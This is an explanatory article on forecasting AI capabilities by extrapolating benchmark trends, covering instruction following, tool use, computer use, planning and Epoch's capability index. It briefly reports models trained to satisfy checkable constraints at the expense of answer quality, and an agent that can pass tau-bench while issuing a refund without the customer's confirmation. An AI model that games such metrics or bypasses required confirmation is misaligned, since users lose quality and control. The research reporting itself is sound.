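# Predicting AI capabilities by extrapolating from skills already observed

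## The method and the terms it uses

Capability extrapolation is a method of forecasting what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do. A forecaster estimates how fast the skills already observed in current systems have been improving, then projects that improvement to a later date. Many published AI forecasts use this method. In a typical example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, projects that if systems keep improving at their current rate, by 2030 they will complete well-specified software engineering tasks that take human engineers several days.

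The main alternative to extrapolating from trends is to estimate a task's intrinsic difficulty from how much computation the human brain spends on it, how much training data exists for it, and how many resources it takes to tell a system whether it has succeeded. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) says that extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting the pace of progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, while intrinsic difficulty is a better guide to tasks that AI cannot yet do at all.

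### A bet made in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT could follow instructions, write plans, and call simple tools such as a web search or a program that runs code. A forecaster could have looked at these skills and predicted that within two or three years they would combine into agents that finish real software tasks. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it the tools and manages the loop.

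Real forecasters made similar bets in 2023. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, gave better than even odds that by the end of 2025 neural networks would "autonomously design, code and distribute whole apps", except the most complex ones. Cotra and Piper (2023), in *Scale, schlep, and systems*, expected agents built on language models to get a lot better, although Auto-GPT, the best-known agent at the time, offered little evidence for this. Auto-GPT was a simple scaffold that took a goal from the user and then had the model prompt itself repeatedly. Users complained that it kept finding reasons to do more research instead of starting the task. The predictions were bets because the component skills had been observed by 2023, but no agent yet combined them into a working whole.

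### Six steps from chatbot to forecast

The forecaster has to list the skills, measure them, put the measurements on a scale, fit a trend, project it, and translate the result back into tasks.

The list consists of observed skills, meaning abilities that current systems already show at some measurable level. In 2023, for example, calling a tool qualified, but running a software project alone for a week did not. The list records capability, which is what a system can do when someone competent has set it up and prompted it, as opposed to what it usually does. The gap can be large. Cotra and Piper give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user has the model reason step by step before it answers. The same model then does substantially better on all kinds of problems, so a forecaster who had watched only casual users would have listed too few skills. The list also concerns frontier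 models, those among the most capable at the time of their release, because the method predicts what the best systems will do, and an average over all models would include small, cheap ones.

Forecasters mostly measure skills with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. The benchmark closest to the 2023 bet, *SWE-bench*, appeared in October of that year. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that had resolved a reported problem and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. A model receives the problem report and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to write its own change. It succeeds if the change applies cleanly and all the associated tests pass, including tests that check whether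 existing functions still work. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the problems.

Claude 2 scored 1.96% when a search program chose the files it saw, and 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the human fix had changed. In both cases, it wrote its change in a single answer rather than working as an agent. The 1.96% therefore measured Claude 2 as a chatbot, while the forecaster was predicting the performance of an agent, which nobody had yet built well.

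A score that low leaves room to measure progress. Jimenez and colleagues wrote that existing benchmarks had reached saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Scores then level off, which a careless reader may mistake for a slowdown in AI. The problem keeps recurring. In May 2026, the evaluation organisation METR, which times how long human experts take to complete its test tasks, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

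Forecasters also need a scale for measuring capability. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, Google's Minerva had reached 50% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Claude 2 scored below 2% on SWE-bench. These percentages share no unit, so they alone can't show whether a five-point gain on one test is a bigger advance than a five-point gain on another. They also can't exceed 100%. MATH scores had risen by more than 30 points in a year, and two more such years would have taken them past that limit. Forecasters therefore convert raw scores into a measure without that limit, such as a single capability score inferred from many benchmarks, or a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can be expected to finish.

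Fitting a trend means estimating the past rate of improvement. First-order forecasting extends that rate into the future, while considering reasons it might slow down or speed up. In *What will GPT-2030 look like*, Steinhardt (2023) contrasted this with what he called zeroth-order forecasting, where people look at the state of the art and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. He thought this habit leads people to underestimate progress in a fast-moving field.

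Extrapolating from past scores is harder than it sounds, as SWE-bench shows. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus about eight months after Claude 2, and in the same kind of test, with a search program choosing the files, it resolved 3.79% of the problems. If the score rises by the same number of points every eight months, the best model will take about 17 more years to resolve half of the problems. If the score grows by the same *factor* every eight months, reaching half will take less than three years. Two points are too few to establish a trend, but they show how much a forecast can depend on the shape of the curve, which the forecaster has to choose.

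Projection extends the curve to the date in question and attaches a range. Steinhardt observed that models in 2023 got "stuck" after generating a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning. His guess for 2030, which he called very rough, was a model that could run for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it. He gave his numerical forecasts ranges meant to cover the middle half of the possibilities. In a footnote he conceded that they were probably too narrow, because he had worked out only the main line of development and had not allowed for "other" options.

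The last step is to translate a point on the curve into tasks an AI could do. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the length of task AI agents could finish had been doubling about every seven months. It concluded that in under five years agents would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. The doubling comes from data, but the conclusion also depends on a judgment that the test tasks resemble the work people actually do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives grounds for caution about that judgment, noting that 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark does not imply that a model can build working software. In one study it cites, an agent's code worked but still needed significant human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

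### What the bet takes for granted

For the 2023 forecaster's method to work, the listed skills had to keep improving, past data had to show how fast they would improve, and the list had to include every skill that mattered to the question.

Cotra and Piper expected continued improvement for two reasons. One was scale, meaning larger models trained with more data and computation. The other was what they called schlep, the unglamorous engineering that turns a language model into a usable system, such as better prompts, extra training on well-chosen data, tools and checking steps. They thought schlep would probably bring major economic change over the following decade even if nobody ever trained a model larger than GPT-4. Having two sources of progress makes the assumption stronger than relying on the trend alone, because one could continue if the other stalled. However, the *International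 AI Safety Report 2026* includes a stall among the plausible paths to 2030. It cites passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, so a forecast made in 1960 by extending the trend would have been wrong.

Even where improvement continues, past data may give only a rough estimate of its pace. Algorithmic efficiency is the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. According to the same review, studies suggest a gain of about 3 times a year but are consistent with anything from 2 to 6, which compounds to between 8 and 216 times over three years. Contamination, which means training a model on questions later used to test it, can also distort the record by raising scores without a matching gain in ability. If newer models have seen more of the questions than older ones, the trend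 looks steeper than it is.

Forecasters most easily overlook the assumption that their list of skills is complete. Even if instruction following, tool use and planning had all improved on schedule after 2023, an agent could still have failed at real software work, because a long task also requires it to notice its mistakes, recover from them, and decide when it has prepared enough. A forecaster who left these abilities off the list would have expected working agents too early. The complaints about Auto-GPT and Steinhardt's remark about models getting stuck both suggested that these abilities were missing. As late as February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described agents that lost track of their progress on longer tasks, and noted that a simple pop-up advertisement could derail one.

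Omissions can also push a forecast the other way. Philosophical Multicore's short essay *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) argues against the common expectation that AI will get better at what it already does but learn nothing new. It dates AI's first functional code, in short snippets that needed human checking, to 2021 and autonomous coding to 2025. A list of observed skills drawn up in 2020 would have omitted programming, and extrapolating from the other skills, however carefully, would not have produced a forecast of coding agents.

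How complete the list of skills must be depends on the question. A short list is enough to predict next year's best score on SWE-bench. Predicting how many programmers companies will employ requires a list that includes abilities SWE-bench wasn't built to measure, such as finding out what a customer wants.

### Rate errors and list errors

Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. A rate error occurs when the forecaster tracks the right ability but misjudges how fast it will improve. A list error occurs when the answer depends on an ability the forecaster was not tracking.

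If a forecaster misjudges the rate of progress, the predicted date will be wrong. Suppose a task lies five doublings beyond what the best systems can do. If each doubling takes seven months, systems will be able to do the task in just under three years; if each takes ten, they will need a little over four. The forecaster can discover the error fairly soon, because new models will land above or below the projected line, and can then refit it.

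A list error gives no such warning, because the forecast can fail even when every curve on the chart matches its projection. Refitting the curves does not help. Someone has to notice the missing ability and find a way to measure it.

The type of error depends on whether the forecaster had already listed the ability and chosen a way to measure it, not on what caused the surprise. If developers discover a new training method and coding scores rise far above the trend, a forecaster who was already tracking coding has still made a rate error.

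Analysts usually check a forecasting method with a backtest, fitting the method to older data and scoring it on newer data. Our forecaster could have taken benchmark results up to the end of 2021, projected them forward, and compared the projection with the results of 2022 and 2023. A backtest is a fair test for rate errors but a weak one for list errors, because the analyst picks the benchmarks with hindsight, from among those that turned out to matter. SWE-bench, for example, did not exist until October 2023, so no forecaster in 2021 could have included it.

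Both kinds of error grow the further ahead one forecasts, so the method suits the near term, here about one to three years ahead. Uncertainty about the rate of progress compounds every year, and a longer period gives new abilities more time to appear. Erdil advises against anchoring on present capabilities, or even on their present rate of change, when forecasting more than "a few years" ahead. One of his examples is the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2012 asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Hanson extended their answers in a straight line and estimated that reaching human level would take a century or longer.

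## How instruction following, tool use and planning are measured

In 2023, the forecaster who expected AI agents to succeed was counting on their ability to follow instructions, use tools and plan. The measured trend in each of these skills depends a good deal on which tasks researchers chose and how they scored them.

### Instruction following

Following an instruction means doing what the user asked, in the way the user asked for it. This is often hard to mark, because two people may disagree about whether a reply has, for example, a funny tone. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by testing only instructions that a short program can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts covering 25 types of instruction. In one prompt, the model must say who built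 the first artificial ice rink, giving a name, a location and a year in fewer than 487 words. The program checks the word count but not whether the name is right.

If a user asks for an email to end with a set sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks prevent an exact match, even though the model arguably complied. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave both a strict score and a loose one, which also passes a reply that complies once the program has removed the formatting or cut the first or last line. They counted successes by instruction and also by prompt, where a single broken instruction fails the whole prompt. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 scored 83.6% by instruction and 76.9% by prompt in November 2023. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 55.8% and 43.1%. The gap between the two scores grows with the number of instructions in a prompt. A model that follows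 each instruction 90% of the time will follow three at once only about 73% of the time, if its failures are independent.

GPT-4 passed three quarters of IFEval's prompts in the first test, so the benchmark never showed frontier models improving from near zero. Much of the later improvement came from small models. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (March 2024) gives 48.5%, averaged over the four ways of scoring, for a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). By July 2025, many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters, according to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). A forecaster who extrapolated from the scores of early 2024 would have correctly expected scores to approach the maximum soon.

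Models can score high on IFEval and still fail to follow unfamiliar instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues built a second benchmark, IFBench, by writing 58 new checkable constraints like IFEval's and attaching them to 300 real, previously unpublished user requests. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the response. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

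Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting: the models had learned IFEval's particular constraints instead of the general skill. The new constraints are also harder by design, so the gap alone doesn't show overfitting. Their training experiments are better evidence. Adding more of IFEval's constraint types to the training data raised IFEval scores but had much less effect on IFBench. A model trained on different numerical ranges from the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20, also did worse than one trained on the test's ranges.

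Training can also raise the score while making the answers worse. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever the program found that its answer met a constraint. One version of Tülu rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Models trained this way tended to prioritize the constraint over the task. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, for example, the recipe is likely to be worse. A forecaster who tracked only IFEval would have recorded an 11-point gain in instruction following and missed the drop in answer quality.

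### Calling functions

Tool use means acting through software. Developers often give a model a list of functions it can call, which are named operations that take inputs, such as looking up an order by its number. In other settings, called computer use, the model gets a screen, a mouse and a keyboard, as a person would. Researchers mostly test function calling and computer use separately.

Early function-calling tests checked only whether a model could write a valid call, according to the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026). The usual benchmark is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. If a user asks for the temperature in Oslo in Celsius, for example, the correct call names the weather function and fills in the city and the unit. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), a program marks the call by breaking it down into a syntax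 tree, a diagram of its parts, and checking the structure. Harmless differences in formatting pass, but a value of the wrong type fails, such as text where the function needs a number. *TinyLLM* (2025) describes other sections of the leaderboard, which cover several calls at once, conversations over several turns, and abstention, where no available function fits and the model should call none.

Writing a valid tool call is a small part of finishing a job. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests whole customer-service conversations, with a second language model playing the customer. The agent can read and change the database of a shop or an airline, and it must follow a policy document. In one conversation, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money,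 but she also wants to know both amounts. The agent should quote $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange, then process only the return.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by issuing the return without the customer's confirmation.

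In June 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, passed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. The older GPT-3.5 passed 20.0% and 10.8%. To test how much these scores depended on following rules, Yao and colleagues removed the policy document. GPT-4o's shop score fell by only 4.4 points, so it had mostly been relying on common sense there. Its airline score fell by about two thirds, to 10.8%, because the baggage and refund rules are harder to guess. A trend in the shop scores would therefore be weak evidence of whether models were getting better at obeying unfamiliar rules.

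A company that deploys such an agent also needs it to succeed every time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent tries a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates for that task are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

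pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For a task with 6 successes in 10 attempts, pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%, and pass@2 is 39/45, or 87%.

GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks when scored on one attempt, but under 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts at a task. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, the second figure would have been only about 2%. It must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which the 61% average doesn't show.

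Scores on the shop tasks then rose quickly and levelled off. In February 2025 Anthropic reported 81.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 20 points above GPT-4o's score eight months earlier. Claude Opus 4, released that May, scored 81.4%. A straight line through the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores would have reached 100% in the autumn of 2025. Errors in the tasks may account for some of the levelling off. When Yao and colleagues read 40 failed conversations in 2024, they traced 4 to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. They fixed those, but any that remained would keep even a perfect agent below 100%.

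According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also operate tools, as on a technical support call. When the company Sierra published the benchmark in June 2025, no model scored above 49% on these tasks. In August OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 97%, so the tasks were saturated in two months, too fast for anyone to fit a trend.

### Operating a computer

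*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the longest record of any computer-use benchmark. It consists of 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop with ordinary programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an email client. The agent looks at the screen and sends mouse and keyboard commands. One task is to delete the cookies that Amazon has left in the browser, and a script then checks the browser's stored data to see whether they are gone. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, often because a feature no longer exists, and the agent passes those by declaring them impossible.

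Computer science students who hadn't used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, taking a median of 112 seconds per task. Later announcements use this result as the human baseline, though people who used these programs every day would presumably do better. The best model in April 2024, GPT-4, completed 12.24%.

Claude scored 14.9% later in 2024 and 72.5% in early 2026, just above the students, according to GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026). In between, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, scored 62.9%, according to gentic.news. By June 2026 Anthropic's strongest models scored about 85%, according to figures that R&D World (2026) compiled from company documents. In the official August results, reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and the top agent system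 scored 90.2%. Scores rose from 12% to 86% in 28 months, but the later ones come from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version that the OSWorld team released in July 2025, so the first and last scores are not strictly from the same test.

A forecaster comparing models' scores in October 2024 would have needed to check which input each model received. Anthropic reported that month that Claude scored 14.9% using screenshots alone. The best screenshot-only score in April had been 5.8%. A straight line through those two scores reaches the human baseline in late 2027, and growth by a constant factor reaches it in the summer of 2025. Claude passed the baseline in February 2026, between those two dates. The more obvious comparison was with GPT-4's 12.24% in April, but GPT-4 had read a text description of everything on the screen. A straight line from that score to Claude's reaches the baseline in 2035.

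A year later, the same extrapolation gives a forecast that is too high instead of too low. Claude's score rose 48 points between October 2024 and September 2025, and a straight line at that rate reaches 100% in June 2026, when the best models scored about 85%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve, which flattens as it nears 100%, is somewhat more accurate. Fitted to the same two scores, it gives 94% for August 2026, compared with the 86.0% that Claude Fable 5 achieved. Progress near the top slowed more than either curve predicts. The last tasks may be harder than the rest, or some of their checking scripts may reject correct work. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that more checking could still reduce such errors.

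### Planning

Planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, when each action changes which actions are possible next. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues built *PlanBench* (2022) to test this in language models, using puzzles that planning researchers had long given to conventional software. In the best known, Blocksworld, the model can move only one block at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, unstack it from another block, put it down or stack it. Suppose a yellow block is on a red one, a blue block is beside them, and the goal is to have the red block on the blue one. A correct plan is to unstack the yellow block, put it down, pick up the red block and stack it on the blue one.

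A program carries out the model's plan one step at a time. The plan passes if every move is legal and the final arrangement meets the goal, so the model gets credit for any valid plan. A separate test requires the plan with the fewest steps or, when actions are weighted, the lowest total weight.

Early language models were bad at planning. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues gave 600 Blocksworld puzzles to two versions of GPT-3, and also tested BLOOM, an open model. No puzzle had more than five blocks, and most could be solved in eight moves or fewer. Neither version of GPT-3 solved any of the five-block puzzles. People taking a preliminary version of the optimal-planning test got 70% right. GPT-4 later solved about a third of the 600.

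Some of the early failures came from the wording of the prompt. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) reports that models given the original PlanBench prompt often mistook the starting arrangement. To fix this, it had the model restate the arrangement in a short form, such as "yellow on red; blue; orange", before planning. Scores from the original prompt may therefore understate the models' abilities. Prompting had limits, though. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) extended the puzzles to 8–20 blocks and found that models succeeded less often as the number of blocks grew.

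In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it on the 600 puzzles, and it solved 97.8%. The best conventional language model in the comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%.

They also used a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the logic of each puzzle but replaces the words, so that a model might have to "attack" an object instead of picking up a block. A conventional planning program solves these puzzles as easily as before, because it works only with the logic. No conventional language model reached 5% on them, which Kambhampati's group took as a sign that language models had been drawing on familiar text about blocks instead of planning. The new model solved 52.8% of the disguised puzzles,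 down from 97.8% with the original wording, so the familiar words were still helping it. But recalling text about blocks can't explain the disguised puzzles it did solve. It solved only 23.6% of a set of longer puzzles, which needed at least 20 moves.

A forecaster in July 2024 could have drawn two trends from the same puzzles. On the ordinary version, the best score had risen from about a third with GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 62.6% with Llama 3.1. A straight line through those scores reaches 98% in early 2026, about a year and a half after a model actually did. On the disguised version, scores had stayed near zero, so extending the trend would not have predicted the 52.8% reached two months later.

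Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp repeated the comparison with newer models and a wider range of puzzles in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA, an established planning program. Disguising the words still lowered the score of every language model they tested, but by less than in earlier studies.

Other researchers have moved planning tests closer to practical work. *PLANET* (2025), a survey of planning benchmarks, includes newer ones built around office tasks and teams of robots. In tests like these, a model has to read, click and remember as well as plan, so researchers can no longer tell from a failure alone which skill was missing.

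### When a test fills up

OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use benchmark, was saturated by June 2026. R&D World's table for that month lists Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4% and its successor, Claude Mythos 5, at 85.0%. With about 369 tasks, a score of 85% varies by chance by roughly plus or minus two points, so this gap is too small to separate the models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark with more room for improvement, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Mythos Preview 77.8%, a gain that did not appear in the computer-use scores.

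Scores on the original SWE-bench have also neared the maximum. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of its tasks.

Forecasters need harder tests to keep tracking a skill as it improves. For computer use, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released *OSWorld 2.0* in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial for an old-fashioned web portal, extract the right amount from messy receipts, match it against emails and bank records, and recover an employee's details from a previous report. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

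Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified and 20.6% on the new benchmark. Because both scores come from the same model, a chart that joined the two series would show a drop in capability that did not occur. Forecasters need models tested on both benchmarks to link the old one to the new one, which is one reason to combine many benchmarks into a single capability score. The new benchmark also makes the differences between models clear again. Opus 4.8 completed about 6% more tasks than GPT-5.5 on the old benchmark and 58% more on the new one.

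The agents clicked and typed competently, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from mistakes and repairing them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models in that comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. The old tasks had a median length of about two minutes, so they could hardly have revealed these weaknesses.

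The benchmark has two scoring rules, which can rank models differently. Each task averages about 27 checkpoints. Partial scoring gives an agent credit for each checkpoint it meets, while binary scoring, as *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines it, counts a task only if the agent earns the full score. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit (49.5% to 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% to 18.2%). The binary score is better for forecasting whether agents can replace human work, because a person still has to find what is missing from a task that is 90% finished. The partial score is more useful for detecting early progress, since it can rise while the binary score is still zero.

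Mixing the two rules would make progress look much faster than it was. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a partial score of 72.6% for that model on OSWorld 2.0. That is 52 points above the 20.6% of three months earlier, but the earlier figure used the other rule, and the partial score for Claude Opus 4.8 is 54.8%. Even the two partial scores are only loosely comparable, because OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark and only the tasks that run without internet access. On those same tasks OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%, so the like-for-like gain is 6.9 points.

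## Combining many test scores into one capability scale

The break between OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 is typical. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. Near-term forecasts cover about the same length of time, so a single benchmark rarely has a long enough history to extrapolate from.

Merging many benchmarks into one capability score produces a longer record and allows comparisons between models that nobody ran on the same test. This works only if the tests have something in common, and they do, since a model that scores well on mathematics questions usually also scores well on coding and general knowledge.

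### A forecast from the common pattern

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto turned this pattern into a forecasting method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it, mainly computation. Researchers had usually found such laws by training a series of models of different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead used the scores of about 100 existing models.

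They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of scores that best separates the models, then the mix that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variation. Within a family of models built to the same recipe, the components rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation, though some families gained more capability than others from the same computation. Finally, they fitted an S-shaped curve linking the components to performance on a harder task.

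One of those harder tasks was acting as an agent. The fitted curve closely predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on non-agent benchmarks. This supports the 2023 bet that component skills would combine into working agents. But fitting the curve required agent results from weaker models, so the method extrapolated an ability that researchers had already measured and could not have revealed one that nobody was testing. A curve fitted to older models may also mispredict newer ones if developers train the newer models more heavily on code than on other skills, as *Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting*, a research proposal, points out.

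### How two scores predict a third

The best-known capability score today is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It adapts item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat exams of different difficulty. In that theory, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Epoch AI treats a whole benchmark as one question and the model's percentage score as the result. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

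expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The expected score flattens out near 100% when capability is far above the difficulty, and near 0% when it is far below.

The slope determines how wide a range of models the benchmark's scores can distinguish. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

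Some invented numbers show how the formula links tests. Suppose an algebra test has difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, and a coding test has difficulty 155 and slope 0.2. A new model scores 73% in algebra. The curve reaches 73% when the slope times the gap (capability minus difficulty) equals 1, so the gap is 10 points and the model's capability is 150. The model scores 27% in coding, which requires the slope times the gap to equal −1, so the gap is −5 points and the capability is again 150. For a physics test with difficulty 165 and slope 0.08, the gap is −15 and the slope times the gap is −1.2. This gives an expected score of 23% before the model has taken the test.

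Real scores rarely all imply the same capability. If the model had scored 50% in coding, that score would have implied a capability of 155, while its algebra score would still have implied 150. A least-squares fit finds the capability that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between expected and actual scores, which here is about 154.5. This is close to the coding estimate because the coding test is steeper. Moving from 150 to 155 raises the expected coding score by 23 percentage points and the expected algebra score by only 9. At the fitted capability, the predicted physics score rises to 30%.

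In practice the difficulties and slopes are unknown too, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities, which is possible because some models have been tested on several benchmarks. If the same ten models all score lower on one benchmark than on another, the fit assigns the first a higher difficulty. It can then estimate the capability of a model tested only on that harder benchmark.

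A score also gives a more precise estimate of capability in the middle of the curve than at the end. *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates the difference for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Under its simplifying assumptions, a model that scores 50% has an estimated capability of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while one that scores 95% has an estimated capability of 176, give or take 4.

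### The first fit and its projection

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so four fifths were missing. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, and others from outside sources that often used different scaffolds for different models.

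The fit used no release dates or training compute figures, yet the capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so a year's progress was about as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

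Extending the line gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, roughly three more steps of that size. They converted this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called the forecast naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend. Slower growth in training computation could flatten the line, and AI systems that speed up AI research could steepen it.

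Using one capability number per model, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues also ran a stronger check, using data from outside the fit. They used about 60% of the models in METR's time-horizon data to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested the relation on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. The median for a single benchmark was 62%, so combining the tests added information.

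The first fit is weakest on the hardest benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on a new, very hard test, and scores at the flat end of the curve give little information about how far the models are from doing well. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Forecasts that use it to predict when models will reach 50% on one of them would therefore tend to be too late.

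### What changed in 2026

The index now covers 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI has also changed the units, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 and placing every other model relative to those two.

The more important change is how the fit estimates uncertainty. In the first version, Ho and colleagues set a model's error bar by shifting its estimated capability until the total error of the fit grew by 5%, an arbitrary threshold. The new version is Bayesian. It starts with a wide range of possible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, and works out how probable each value is given the scores. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives two reasons for the switch: the uncertainty estimates are better justified, and models can be compared directly.

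Epoch AI now gives each model an average estimate and a 90% interval. For example, OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. Because both estimates are uncertain, a forecaster would be wrong to treat the gap between them as an exact measure of progress.

The new fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and models the noise as smaller near 0% and 100% than in the middle. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the index, because scores at the extremes provide little information about its capability level.

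Epoch AI models the noise in scores with a beta distribution, a probability curve that cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so the fit replaces a perfect score with 99.9%. Tim H reported in November 2026, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, that the results depend on this choice. The likely reason is that the logistic curve flattens near the top, so small differences in score there correspond to large differences in capability. On a test with a slope of 0.1, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 69 points above the test's difficulty and 99.99% to one 92 points above it, and a perfect score doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

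### A profile of skills instead of one number

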